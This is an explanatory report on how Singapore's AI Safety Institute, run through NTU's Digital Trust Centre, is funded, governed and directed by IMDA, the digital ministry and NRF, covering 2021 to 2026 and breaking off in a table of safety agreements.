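# Funding and governance of Singapore's AI Safety Institute

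## The institute and the public bodies behind it

A national AI safety institute is a publicly funded body that tests advanced AI systems, develops better ways to test them, and shares the results with its own government and similar institutes abroad. Britain and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. These institutes mostly do science rather than regulation, and seldom have the power to keep a faulty model off the market. In May 2024, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), which runs on a S$50 million grant from two government bodies. The centre originally worked on trust technologies, which are tools that verify identity, protect privacy when organisations share data, or test whether a digital system is reliable.

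Much of the institute's current work is testing in languages other than English. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, it has translated local safety benchmarks with Japan's institute. It has worked with Canada's institute to check whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. It has also tested with South Korea's institute whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, leak data during routine jobs. It also does a smaller amount of work on social effects such as emotional dependence on AI and the habit of relying on it to think.

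Four public bodies stand behind this work: a ministry, a statutory board, a research funder and a university.

### The ministry

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets digital policy, and its minister answers for that policy in Parliament. According to MDDI's *Our purpose*, its remit covers the infocomm, cybersecurity and media sectors, the government's own digital services and the public libraries. The minister is Josephine Teo, who held the post under the ministry's old name and still held it in September 2026, according to CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026).

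The ministry was called the Ministry of Communications and Information (MCI) until 8 July 2024, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Changes to Cabinet and Other Appointments (May 2024)* (2024). IMDA gave the DTC its new role some weeks earlier, so the earliest documents about the institute date from the MCI period.

The larger change had come in October 2023. *Smart Nation and Digital Government Group and MCI to merge* (MDDI, 2023) announced that the ministry's digital development work would join the group that ran the Smart Nation strategy and put government services online. The merged group formally belonged to the Prime Minister's Office, but MCI began administering it on 23 October. In August 2024, MDDI (2024) told Parliament that its new name was a natural progression from this wider scope of work. Very little changed for the institute, because the statutory boards under the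 ministry kept their status and structure and the same minister stayed in charge.

### IMDA and what a statutory board is

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) develops and regulates Singapore's infocomm and media industries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's website describes IMDA as the "overall government agency" for the institute, responsible for developing baseline policy, representing the institute to other governments and their institutes, and working with the DTC on the technical side. MDDI also has a role in foreign dealings. It signed the arrangement for cooperation with the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *EU and Singapore strengthen cooperation on AI safety* (2024). Both bodies have made agreements with companies. IMDA entered a partnership with Microsoft in June 2026, as CNA reported in *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft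 partnership* (2026), and MDDI signed with Anthropic in October, as Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*.

IMDA is a statutory board. In *Speech on Public Sector (Governance) Bill*, Ong Ye Kung (2018), the minister who took the bill through Parliament, said that ministries set the policy direction and statutory boards put it into effect. There were 61 statutory boards at the time. Each has its own Act, its own board of directors and a legal existence separate from its ministry, so it can own land, issue bonds and set some of its own terms of employment. IMDA's Act dates from 2016. The functions that Legal Wires quotes in *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016* include promoting research and development and representing Singapore abroad. These are broad enough to cover most of what IMDA does for the institute.

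The minister keeps some control over the statutory board even though it is a separate body. In *Reply on Public Sector (Governance) Bill*, from the same debate, Ong (2018) compared the minister to a head of department who gives staff room to work but has to answer for them when something goes wrong. The minister can give the board binding directions. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, but the minister must approve the choice and the Public Service Commission, a constitutional body that oversees public appointments, must concur.

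Policy usually reaches a statutory board through routine work with its ministry rather than a formal order. Ong said that officials from the ministry and the board develop options together, a paper goes to the minister, or to the Cabinet on bigger issues, and the board receives the decision in the notes of the meeting. Outsiders would find little record of a decision about the institute made this way.

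A minister's direction cannot contradict written law or settle an individual case, such as which bidder should win a board's contract. It also cannot interfere with functions that the law requires a board to perform independently, and Ong gave IMDA's licensing decisions as an example. Research priorities have no such protection in his account, so the minister could presumably tell IMDA to put more or less weight on AI safety.

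In financial matters, ministerial responsibility means in practice that a board has reporting duties. The Public Service Division's *Public Consultation on the Public Sector Governance Bill* (2017) lists a board's duties to adopt budget estimates, keep proper accounts, have them audited, and present an annual report to Parliament. These duties apply to the board as a whole, and none requires IMDA to publish what it spends on one programme. A member of Parliament who wanted the figure for the institute would have to ask the minister.

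The ministry's influence is easy to see in IMDA's senior posts. The minister appointed Russell Tham, an executive at the state investment company Temasek, as chairman from 15 March 2024, according to MDDI's *Appointment of New Chairman to the Infocomm Media Development Authority Board* (2024). IMDA's *Our Board of Directors* lists a permanent secretary from the ministry, the top grade of civil servant, as deputy chairman, although it still shows the previous chief executive. The ministry announced the current chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, who took over on 1 November 2025, in MDDI's *New Chief Executive Appointments in the Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2025). In May 2026, a junior minister, acting for the minister, moved the bill to amend IMDA's Act, according to Tan's *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading* (2026).

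### The second funder and the host

The National Research Foundation (NRF), which plans and funds national research programmes, is outside this chain. The Cabinet list of May 2024 from the Prime Minister's Office puts NRF under the Prime Minister, with a deputy prime minister assisting, so the DTC's two funders answer to different members of the Cabinet. According to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, both paid under RIE2025, the government's research budget for 2021 to 2025. Neither has published how they split the S$50 million, so it is unknown how much of the institute's base funding came from NRF and falls outside MDDI's responsibility.

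IMDA appointed NTU, the host university, to establish the centre in 2022, according to EDB's *NTU to set up $50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*. NTU is not a statutory board and has its own trustees. The senior civil servant listed in NTU's *Board of Trustees* comes from the Ministry of Education. The digital minister's power to direct IMDA therefore does not extend to NTU. The terms of the grant, which are not public, presumably determine what IMDA can require of the university.

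Lam Kwok Yan, a cybersecurity researcher, leads the centre. He is also a professor and an associate vice president at NTU. SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025), a speaker page from a Singapore government conference on AI, lists him as executive director of both the DTC and the institute. His co-director, the mathematician Wang Huaxiong, is also an NTU professor.

The Digital Trust Centre's *Our People* page lists about thirty other staff. Six of them include the safety of AI systems among their interests, and six include blockchain. No public document names their employer, but it is almost certainly NTU, because the list is on NTU's website, the posts are ordinary university grades such as research fellow and research engineer, and the centre's enquiries go to an NTU address. IMDA handles the institute's policy and foreign relations, and does not publish how many staff it assigns to that work.

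The same list from the Digital Trust Centre has two committees. One looks like a governing or steering board. IMDA's chief executive and an NTU vice president co-chair it, and its fifteen members include officials from NRF, the digital ministry, the Cyber Security Agency and the Ministry of Defence, as well as people from Temasek, Google Cloud and Salesforce. The other looks like a scientific panel. It has seven researchers from Singapore's universities and its main public research agency, under a chairman from Singapore Management University.

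This is the best public evidence of how the funders steer the centre, but it is out of date and lists only names. It uses the ministry's old name and lists Lew Chuen Hong as IMDA's co-chairman, though he has since left IMDA's top post. It is not publicly known whether the larger committee approves the centre's budget, sets its research programme or only gives advice. No separate committee for the institute has been made public.

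### Money and direction

The table below covers only what these bodies do for the centre and the institute. "No public document" marks each gap.

| Body | Money: who grants it | Money: who receives it | Direction: who sets the work | Direction: who reports to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDDI | No public document | No public document | The minister, or the Cabinet on bigger issues | The minister answers to Parliament |
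| IMDA | RIE2025 budget; size of IMDA's share: no public document | The DTC | IMDA's board, within the minister's directions | IMDA answers to the digital minister |
| NRF | RIE2025 budget; size of NRF's share: no public document | The DTC | No public document on NRF's say over the institute | NRF answers to the Prime Minister (as of May 2024) |
| NTU | No public document | No public document | IMDA appointed NTU as host; terms: no public document | NTU answers to its trustees; for the centre: no public document |
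| DTC | IMDA and NRF, S$50 million together | Its own programmes, and other universities and institutes through grant calls | IMDA has the overall role; powers of the joint committee: no public document | No public document |

The DTC also gives grants. Its 2023 *Research Grant Call* offered universities and research institutes up to S$2 million a project for up to three years. IMDA's *Digital Trust Centre (DTC Singapore) Innovation Grant Call* (2024) offered up to S$1 million over twelve months for joint work with companies. Some of the S$50 million therefore goes to outside projects on encryption, digital identity and other subjects that may have nothing to do with AI safety.

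### Three official accounts of one institute

Singapore's public bodies describe the relationship between the Digital Trust Centre (DTC) and the AI Safety Institute inconsistently. IMDA writes on its trust technologies page that the DTC was designated as the institute in 2024, and NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes it in much the same way. But IMDA wrote in its 2024 grant notice that the DTC "also houses" the institute, which suggests that the institute is a unit inside a larger centre. The DTC's *About Us* page gives both descriptions a few paragraphs apart.

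The institute's website suggests a third arrangement, close to a joint operation, in which the DTC is the designated institute but works "in partnership" with IMDA, which retains responsibility for policy and foreign relations. IMDA's March 2026 article *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* instead lists the DTC and the institute as two separate entities. It also assigns policy development to the institute, whereas the website assigns it to IMDA.

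How much Singapore spends on its AI safety institute depends on the institute's relationship to the DTC and IMDA. If the DTC is the institute, the answer is the S$50 million grant, though that is surely too high as a measure of spending on safety work, because the grant also pays for the blockchain researchers and the outside grants. If the DTC only houses the institute, the budget is some part of the grant, and nobody has published which part. If IMDA and the DTC run the institute together, the grant doesn't cover the full cost, since IMDA's policy staff and their travel to meetings abroad are also costs of the institute and would appear in IMDA's accounts.

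Describing the Singapore AI Safety Institute as a joint effort fits its work best. For example, the institute calls the open-source testing tool Moonshot "our" tool and uses it in joint tests with other countries, but IMDA says one of its own groups developed it. Whether the money for Moonshot counts as spending on the institute depends on which description one uses.

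## From a trust technology centre to a safety institute, 2021 to 2024

The S$50 million behind the institute was announced before any AI safety institute existed. On 14 July 2021, the minister, Josephine Teo, said at an AI conference that IMDA and NRF would spend it on "digital trust" over five years. IMDA's *Singapore to invest S$50 million over next five years* (2021) gives mostly commercial reasons. Officials expected the global market for digital trust to grow exponentially and wanted Singapore to do well in it as a trusted place for digital business.

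The money was for three kinds of trust technology: privacy, identity and testing. Teo talked about AI governance in the same speech, but none of the three areas was specifically about AI. IMDA did not mention a new centre, and planned to bring universities, research institutes and companies together itself.

### The launch of the centre

Teo announced the Digital Trust Centre at the same annual conference on 1 June 2022. NTU would host it, and the S$50 million would come from the RIE2025 research budget. The plan now included AI. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), the centre would work on privacy tools and on technology that helps verify and explain how AI systems perform.

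IMDA gave the centre four tasks:

- pay for research on trust technologies at universities and research institutes
- help researchers and companies turn ideas into products they can sell
- run a sandbox, a protected computing environment where businesses can try out ways of sharing data
- train 100 researchers in digital trust

At the same conference, Teo presented AI Verify, a toolkit that companies can use to test their AI systems and show others the results. IMDA had built it with Singapore's data protection commission, and ten companies had helped test it. Singapore's practical work on testing AI therefore started inside IMDA, while the DTC got the longer-term research.

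The DTC's first international project was about privacy. IMDA signed an MOU with a Montreal centre that supports the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that cooperate on AI policy. The two sides wanted to show how privacy tools could help organisations use each other's data across borders without breaking the rules, and the DTC was to do the work.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute says the grant started on 1 October 2022, four months after the launch and more than fourteen months after the original promise.

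Some reports gave the grant in the wrong currency. Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies* put it at US$50 million, but it was S$50 million, or about US$37 million. That matches the figure for setup funding in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a comparison of institutes in different countries. The mistake is easy to make because the DTC's own website gives the sum as "$50 million" without specifying the currency.

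### How much of the grant was for AI safety

The DTC divides trust technologies into four areas. Only one of them, trusted accreditation, is mainly about testing AI.

**Trusted analysis** means getting useful results from data while keeping the data private. One method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. Another is federated learning, in which several organisations jointly train an AI model without handing over their data.

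Trusted identity covers digital IDs, biometric checks, and records that people can verify without relying on a central authority. Much of this work uses blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter.

Trusted compute is about knowing that a computer did what it was supposed to do. For example, researchers might run a program in a sealed-off part of a processor or find ways to prove that a remote machine gave the right answer.

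**Trusted accreditation** covers testing and certifying products. In its 2023 call for research proposals, the Digital Trust Centre asked for work on four problems in AI models: unfair bias, decisions that nobody can explain, failures under attack or in unusual conditions, and hallucination, where a model generates false information.

The DTC was already funding some AI safety research before it became the safety institute, as the 2023 call came almost eleven months earlier. The 2024 call for joint projects with companies opened on 17 June, less than four weeks after the designation. In Digital Trust Centre's *Innovation Grant Call*, accreditation had expanded to include "Safe AI", covering the risks that the most advanced models pose to society and public safety. The examples included harmful content, disinformation and value alignment, which means getting a model to act on the values people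 want it to have.

The Digital Trust Centre's *Grant Calls* lists seventeen winning projects in two groups, which appear to match the 2023 research call and the 2024 innovation call. The table below sorts the projects by title to give a better idea of where the money went.

| Main subject | Research call, 2023 | Innovation call, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing AI models or making them safer | 5 | 2 |
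| Privacy and data sharing | 2 | 4 |
| Digital identity and blockchain | 1 | 2 |
| Checking that a computation is correct | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 8 |

Seven of the seventeen projects are about AI safety in a broad sense, including work on bias testing, hallucination and the risks of image generators. The other ten include a system for monitoring incidents in preschools without identifying anyone, a way for shipping companies to predict fuel use together, and a data feed for financial products that run on several blockchains. A few titles could go in more than one row, such as one of the seven that uses blockchain to check the safety of AI.

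The share of AI safety projects fell after the designation, from five of nine to two of eight. The rules of the innovation call probably contributed. Every team had to start from a specific real-life problem that trust technology could solve. Its partner company had to contribute staff time, and any cash the company put in affected who would own the resulting inventions. These rules make sense for turning research into products, but they suit a project to help a hospital share patient data better than basic research on how to test a powerful model.

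The DTC has not published how much each project received, but its funding limits allow a rough calculation. Nine research projects at up to S$2 million each and eight innovation projects at up to S$1 million each come to at most S$26 million, just over half of the S$50 million grant. The seven AI safety projects could have received at most S$12 million of that. These sums include overheads for the universities and institutes. The rest of the grant had to cover the centre's own staff, the sandbox, training and any other activities. Some of those staff also work on AI safety, so the grant's total support for safety work could exceed S$12 million.

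The Singapore AI Safety Institute takes a more generous view of the older projects, and its NTU page lists six of the nine as relevant to its work. The sixth is the one on checking computations, which the institute connects to improving language models. It also connects a project on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI through rewards, to disinformation and hallucination. Neither topic appears in the project's title, so the institute seems to have made the link afterwards.

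### The second national AI strategy

The government published its second national AI strategy, NAIS 2.0, in December 2023, between the DTC's two grant calls. It had consulted more than 300 experts and organisations, according to MDDI's *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*. The strategy mainly aims to make Singapore good at AI and get people to use it.

The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) has two goals. "Excellence" means becoming very strong in a few chosen areas of AI, and "empowerment" means helping people and businesses use AI with confidence. To meet these goals, the government planned fifteen actions over three to five years. It grouped the actions under ten "enablers", such as talent and data, and organised the enablers into three "systems".

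| System | Enablers | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Activity Drivers | Industry, Government, Research | 1 to 4: company AI centres, start-ups, public services and research plans |
| People & Communities | Talent, Capabilities, Placemaking | 5 to 9: top researchers, a pool of 15,000 AI practitioners, business adoption, worker training and a physical site for AI |
| Infrastructure & Environment | Compute, Data, Trusted Environment, Leader in Thought and Action | 10 to 15: computing power, privacy tools, government data, regulation, security and international work |

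Safety comes under Trusted Environment, which has two actions. In Action 13, on regulation, the government promised to keep its AI guidelines and AI Verify up to date, match its rules to the level of risk, and consider changes to the law. It also promised to work with partners on research, "particularly around alignment and evaluations", which is the closest the strategy comes to describing the work of a safety institute. Action 14, on security, includes plans for joint teams that would attack AI systems to find their weak points.

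The government's list of risks included poor-quality models, scams and cyberattacks, as well as fears that people could lose control of AI or that AI could threaten human existence. It did not say how seriously it took those last two. It admitted that it needed to learn more about how AI works and which tests and benchmarks to use, and a safety institute could help with that.

However, neither the DTC nor a safety institute appears in the main text of the strategy or in its fifteen actions. The world's first safety institutes were then only a month old, and IMDA would not designate Singapore's for another five months. The strategy is also vague about who should do the safety work. In Actions 13 and 14, "the Government" makes every commitment, with help from unnamed partners. Regulators are to coordinate through a common platform, but the strategy does not assign a ministry or agency to run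 it. None of the fifteen actions comes with a budget.

The institute therefore fits the strategy, although it was not part of the original plan. Its testing research belongs under Action 13, and its work with foreign institutes belongs under Action 15, in which the government promised to be a serious international partner on AI. But the DTC as it was in 2023 best matches Action 11, on data, in which the government promised to support research on privacy tools. The government's examples included homomorphic encryption and federated learning, both of which the DTC was already funding.

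### The designation in May 2024

IMDA designated the DTC as Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, the date on both NTU's notice and IMDA's factsheet (2024). That was the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and Britain organised as a follow-up to Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was due to join the leaders' session by video on 21 May, and a junior minister from the digital ministry was in Seoul, according to *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024).

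The timing was almost certainly deliberate. At the session on 21 May, the leaders agreed to connect their publicly backed safety institutes in a network, whose members would share what they learned about the abilities and risks of AI models and make their technical work compatible. A country needed an institute to take part fully, and the designation gave Singapore one in time. The UK government already counted Singapore among the countries with such an institution, alongside the United States and Japan, in its press release on the agreement, so Singapore had presumably told its partners about the designation beforehand.

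IMDA gave the institute four research areas:

- ways of testing and evaluating AI models
- safe practices for designing, building and using models
- content assurance, which means dealing with the risks of AI-generated material
- governance and policy

Testing was already part of the DTC's work under trusted accreditation. The others were newer, at least as separate areas. The research topics listed on the institute's NTU page include watermarks that show where AI-generated content came from, filters against harmful output, and using one language model to attack another. They also include teaching language models specialist knowledge, which sounds more like making AI useful than making it safe.

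IMDA also promised that the institute would provide "science-based input" to IMDA's work on AI governance. Policy decisions stayed with the government. IMDA didn't say what form the advice would take, whether it would be public, or whether anyone had to respond to it.

The other part of the plan was cooperation abroad. IMDA said the institute was in talks with its American and British counterparts about joint research, sharing good practice and training more AI safety experts.

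The designation does not appear to have come with new money. Neither IMDA's description of it nor NTU's notice mentions any, and the only funding listed on the institute's website is the S$50 million grant that began in October 2022. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* therefore gives the right amount for Singapore, but calling it "setup funding" is slightly misleading, because the money set up the Digital Trust Centre at a time when no country had a safety institute.

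### Was an existing centre a good choice?

Neither IMDA nor NTU has publicly explained why the DTC got the job instead of a new body. Speed is the most likely reason. A new institute would have needed a budget, a director, staff and offices, so Singapore would probably have gone to Seoul with only a plan. The DTC already had all four, as well as a grant that was less than two years old.

The DTC also had relevant research under way. More than half of the projects from the 2023 call, which were due to start from December of that year, were about testing AI or making it safer. The projects brought in researchers from NTU, the National University of Singapore and A*STAR, the main public research agency. IMDA wanted the institute to bring together Singapore's AI safety research, which the DTC had already begun to do through its grants.

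Some of the older work could also be useful for safety. AI companies are often reluctant to let outsiders examine their models, because the models are valuable and easy to copy. The DTC was already funding research on ways to compute without revealing the data or the model. If these methods become fast enough, an outside tester could check a company's model without getting a copy of it.

The main disadvantage is that the government had designed the centre for a different purpose. Britain also built its institute on an existing body, the Frontier AI Taskforce, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes the taskforce as the first state body dedicated to the safety of advanced AI. The DTC's targets covered trained researchers, products for companies and Singapore's reputation as a trusted hub. The Singapore AI Safety Institute says that the DTC's objectives align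 with its own, but the ones it lists are helping industry to go digital and building up talent, and a centre could do both well without finding any dangerous flaws in AI models.

The budget was also hard to change quickly. By May 2024, the DTC had already awarded grants from its research call, for projects that could last up to three years. It also had a pool of engineers to support these projects, but their listed skills were in web services, networks, cloud computing, general software and privacy tools, not in testing advanced AI models. With no new money, the institute could expand its safety work only by using what was left of the grant or relying on IMDA's own staff.

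The DTC was probably the right choice in May 2024, because Singapore needed a credible institute quickly and no other publicly known option was as ready. The choice looks weaker as a long-term plan, because the new title did not change the grant's purpose.

Two years later, the government still seemed to think of the DTC mainly as a centre for privacy research. In May 2026 it published a progress report on the strategy, *NAIS update*. In the chapter on data, the government credits the DTC with supporting research on trusted data sharing. The chapter on Trusted Environment, which covers AI testing and safety, names several tools, a foundation and a research centre for online safety, but not the AI Safety Institute.

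## Public money for AI research and the institute's share, 2024 to 2026

The DTC became the AI Safety Institute without any new money, but Singapore has since announced much larger sums for AI. The table below lists five announcements from February 2024 to February 2026. None included a sum for the institute, and only one, the national research budget for 2026 to 2030, mentions the DTC. For the AI items in the 2025 and 2026 budgets, the table uses the government's summary in its May 2026 strategy update.

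| Announcement | Sum | Years | Source of the money | Main purposes | Institute or DTC named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 2024 | Over S$1 billion | Five years from 2024 | National budget | Computing power, talent and industry | Neither |
| Budget 2025 | S$150 million | Not given | National budget | Cloud computing and advice for companies | Neither |
| RIE2030, December 2025 | S$37 billion for all fields | Financial years 2026 to 2030 | National research budget | Research, talent and start-ups | DTC, with no sum |
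| NAIRD Plan, January 2026 | Over S$1 billion | 2025 to 2030 | RIE2025 and RIE2030 | Public AI research and research talent | Neither |
| Budget 2026 | No total given | Not given | National budget | Using AI to transform four sectors | Neither |

### Two sums of S$1 billion

The sums in Budget 2024 and the National AI Research and Development (NAIRD) Plan are easy to confuse because both are "over S$1 billion" for AI over five years.

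Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, announced the first sum on 16 February 2024. According to the Ministry of Finance's *Pursuing Better Growth And Jobs*, the money was for AI computing power, talent and industry development, in support of NAIS 2.0. Two weeks later, MDDI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) initiatives launched to uplift Singapore's economic potential* (2024) gave amounts for some of the projects: up to S$500 million for high-performance computing, over S$20 million for training AI students, including scholarships and overseas internships, and S$7 million for a new master's programme. These come to about half of the total.

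The ministry also named "trusted environment", the part of the strategy that covers AI safety, as one of its four priorities for 2024. Under that priority it listed only guidelines on the use of personal data and a review of whether generative AI needed more such guidelines, and neither had a budget.

Almost two years later, on 24 January 2026, MDDI announced the second sum in *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). The government would spend over S$1 billion on public AI research from 2025 to 2030. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years* that this funding followed an earlier tranche of over S$500 million for 2019 to 2023. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*, Teo (2026), the digital minister, described the plan as a collaboration between NRF and her ministry.

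The 2024 money is therefore mainly for computers, skills and companies, while the NAIRD money is mainly for researchers in public institutions. MDDI called the NAIRD money an "additional" investment, which suggests that it is separate from the 2024 money, although the word could mean that it comes on top of earlier research funding. The two overlap in places. The AI Visiting Professorship, which pairs foreign researchers with local ones, was among the 2024 initiatives and will also get NAIRD money. Adding the two sums to get S$2 billion could count some spending twice.

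The AI item in Budget 2025 was smaller and had little to do with research. The Government of Singapore describes it as a S$150 million programme that gives companies cloud credits, AI tools and consultancy through Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. More than 350 companies had joined by May 2026.

### The DTC in the new research budget

The government announced RIE2030, its research budget for all fields, on 5 December 2025. The total is S$37 billion, about 1% of Singapore's GDP and 32% more than RIE2025. The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council, chaired by Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong, later published the details in its *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*. The council has allocated S$31 billion so far and reserved S$5 billion for later needs and S$1 billion for research infrastructure.

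About S$1.2 billion goes to "Smart Nation and Digital Economy", the part of the budget that covers AI, quantum technology, digital trust and cybersecurity. In that area, the council expects the DTC to provide a common platform to develop and test technologies for safe and trustworthy AI and turn them into products. This role is much closer to a safety institute's work than the privacy research for which the government credited the DTC in May 2026. It is also the best sign that the government expects the centre to outlast its first grant, because RIE2030 runs until March 2031. The council does not specify a sum for the DTC or mention that it is also the AI Safety Institute.

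The DTC may have to compete for a fairly small amount of money. The council describes the NAIRD money as "committed under RIE2030". If all of it came out of the S$1.2 billion, almost nothing would be left for quantum technology, cybersecurity or the DTC. Lee reported that the money comes from both RIE2025 and RIE2030, which is more plausible because the NAIRD Plan starts a year before RIE2030. The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council also notes that AI money allocated under RIE2025 will continue to be spent during the RIE2030 period.

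RIE2030 will also fund a new AI security programme, which will study AI as a target of attacks, a tool for attackers and defenders, and a threat in itself. Some of this research overlaps with the institute's testing work, but the new programme is part of the national cybersecurity research programme, and the council does not mention a role for the DTC.

### How the NAIRD Plan could pay for safety research

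The NAIRD Plan has three parts: fundamental research, applied research and talent. Under fundamental research, the government will set up AI Research Centres of Excellence in public research institutions. Singapore already has more than 60 AI centres run by companies, but Lee reported that the new centres will be fewer and will each get more money.

The centres will work on four priorities: AI that uses less energy and data, responsible AI, new methods of building AI, and general-purpose AI. Safety research fits best under responsible AI, but it is unclear how broadly the government defines that term. Lee describes it as designing systems that guard against malicious misuse, such as producing harmful content. That description would leave out much of what the institute studies, including AI agents that leak data during routine tasks when nobody is trying to misuse them.

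Teo seemed to mean something broader. In her speech, she said she had just discussed responsible AI with Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who had helped lead an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in 2025. In May 2026, the Government of Singapore explicitly promised to invest in AI safety and security research, partly through the new centres, so at least some NAIRD money should reach safety research.

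It is unclear whether this money will reach the DTC. The government does not appear to have named a centre for responsible AI or chosen a host for one. The RIE2030 plan still describes the AI centres in the future tense. The plan names the National University of Singapore as host of a new marine science centre, so the Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council would probably have named hosts for the AI centres too if it had been ready to.

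The DTC could make a case for hosting a centre on responsible AI, since it already has staff, research projects and a national role in the field. But the council wants "globally leading AI researchers" to run the new centres, and the DTC's two directors are a cybersecurity researcher and a mathematician. The DTC may have a better chance as a partner, because Teo expects the centres to work with other researchers in Singapore and share their discoveries openly. If another institution hosts the centre, a better-funded group on a different campus could be doing similar research to Singapore's official safety institute.

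AI Singapore, a national programme that supports AI research, training and use in industry, will also help deliver the NAIRD Plan. According to MDDI's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026), the programme is driven by the ministry and the DTC's two funders, IMDA and NRF. Christian Wolfrum, the provost of NTU, became its executive chairman on 1 July 2026. A senior official at the DTC's host university is therefore involved in delivering the plan, though the announcement does not mention the DTC.

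AI Singapore also offers grants for safety research. Its *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offered up to S$1.2 million a project over three years, with up to S$900,000 for technical researchers and S$300,000 for social scientists or humanities scholars. One of its four themes was the control of AI agents, including alignment and safety. The projects were due to start in January 2026. Any estimate of Singapore's spending on AI safety research therefore has to include grants like these as well as the DTC.

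### Why there is no public breakdown

Members of Parliament asked about AI spending twice in February 2026, and neither reply included a figure. On 12 February, Gerald Giam asked for the projected cost of the government's plans for an "AI-empowered economy" and for global leadership in growth areas. MDDI (2026) referred him to the upcoming budget.

That budget introduced national AI "missions" in advanced manufacturing, finance, transport connections and healthcare, under the new National AI Council. The Government of Singapore described the missions at length in May 2026 but did not say what they would cost. The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council later wrote only that they would get more research money "as needed".

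On 24 February, He Ting Ru asked how the government would divide the NAIRD money between the three parts of the plan, and on what principles. MDDI (2026) answered in writing that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations", so that it could respond to new opportunities and changing needs. It said it relied on sound processes and relevant experts, and that the usual governance rules for public research programmes applied.

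There is a reasonable case for not publishing how the money is divided. AI changes quickly, and a division that made sense in January 2026 could be a poor one two years later. Universities may treat a published figure as a promise and fight any attempt to move the money. Applicants might also base their bids on the amount available instead of what their research needs.

But He had asked about three broad categories, and a rough range for each would have answered her question. The government publishes such figures elsewhere. RIE2030 includes S$800 million each for a semiconductor programme and a transport programme, with a note that the overall budget may change. The ministry could also publish what it has already spent without limiting its future choices.

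The need for flexibility is therefore a convincing reason to keep the budgets of individual projects secret, but a weak reason to do so for whole areas of research. The secrecy is a particular problem for AI safety, which falls under one of four priorities within one of three parts of the plan. Nobody outside the government can tell whether safety research will get S$10 million or S$200 million, which makes it hard to hold the ministry to its promise to invest in this research.

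### What S$10 million a year means

The institute has no separate budget, so the DTC's grant is the best starting point for an estimate. The grant is S$50 million over five years, an average of S$10 million a year. It covers the whole centre, so the institute's share must be smaller.

The grant's five-year term is an assumption. The Edge Singapore reported it in July 2021, before the Digital Trust Centre existed, and the centre gives no end date. If the funders kept to five years and counted from the actual start on 1 October 2022, the grant will end on 30 September 2027.

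If the five years instead ran from the announcement in July 2021, the money was meant to last less than four years from the actual start, at about S$13 million a year. If the funders have allowed a sixth year because of the late start, the average falls to just over S$8 million. The true average is probably between these figures. It would not be unusual for the grant to continue after RIE2025 ends, since other AI programmes funded from that budget are doing so.

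The Digital Trust Centre (DTC) almost certainly spent its grant unevenly. The first outside research projects were not due to start until December 2023, fourteen months into the grant, so the DTC probably spent less than the annual average in its first year and more after that. Much of this work is now ending. Projects from the first call could last up to three years, and the DTC quotes several doctoral students whose scholarships ran from 2022 to 2026.

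Neither IMDA nor NRF appears to have announced a renewal or a top-up. The DTC's place in RIE2030 suggests more money is coming, but if the September 2027 date is right, the funders have about ten months left to arrange it. Researchers on fixed contracts may start looking for other jobs well before then.

IMDA also supports the institute's work with staff time that the grant does not cover, but it has not published what this costs. The DTC advertises two joint laboratories that NTU runs with Mastercard and the payments company Ant International, but these work on cybersecurity and privacy. The DTC does not say how much the companies contribute.

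The NAIRD plan averages at least S$200 million a year, about twenty times the DTC's grant. If the government spent 5% of the plan's total on safety research, that would match the entire S$50 million grant.

The DTC's grant is small by international standards, judging by Britain's institute. In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million (about S$165 million at the time) for the taskforce that grew into its institute, now called the AI Security Institute. That was more than three times the DTC's whole grant. The comparison is rough because the British figure was start-up money, not the institute's current annual budget, and because the taskforce, unlike the DTC, focused on advanced AI. Excluding the DTC's unrelated work would widen the gap, while including IMDA's spending on AI safety would narrow it.

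## How IMDA and the ministry have directed safety work, 2024 to 2026

The government says little about the institute's money, but it announces its AI safety agreements, which show who acts for the institute in practice. The DTC did not sign any of three such agreements, which are with the British government, Microsoft and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

### Three safety agreements

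The table draws mainly on three news reports: Thian's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*, Lee's *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026), and one by Koh.

| Agreement | Who signed | Main promises | Institute's part | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, November 2024 | Josephine Teo and Peter Kyle, the two technology ministers | Research, international standards, exchanges between the two institutes, testing frameworks | Named as one of the bodies doing the work | None mentioned |
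| Microsoft, 12 June 2026 | IMDA and Microsoft | New testing methods, including for different languages, and sharing good practice | None specified | The two sides will "explore ways" to get it |
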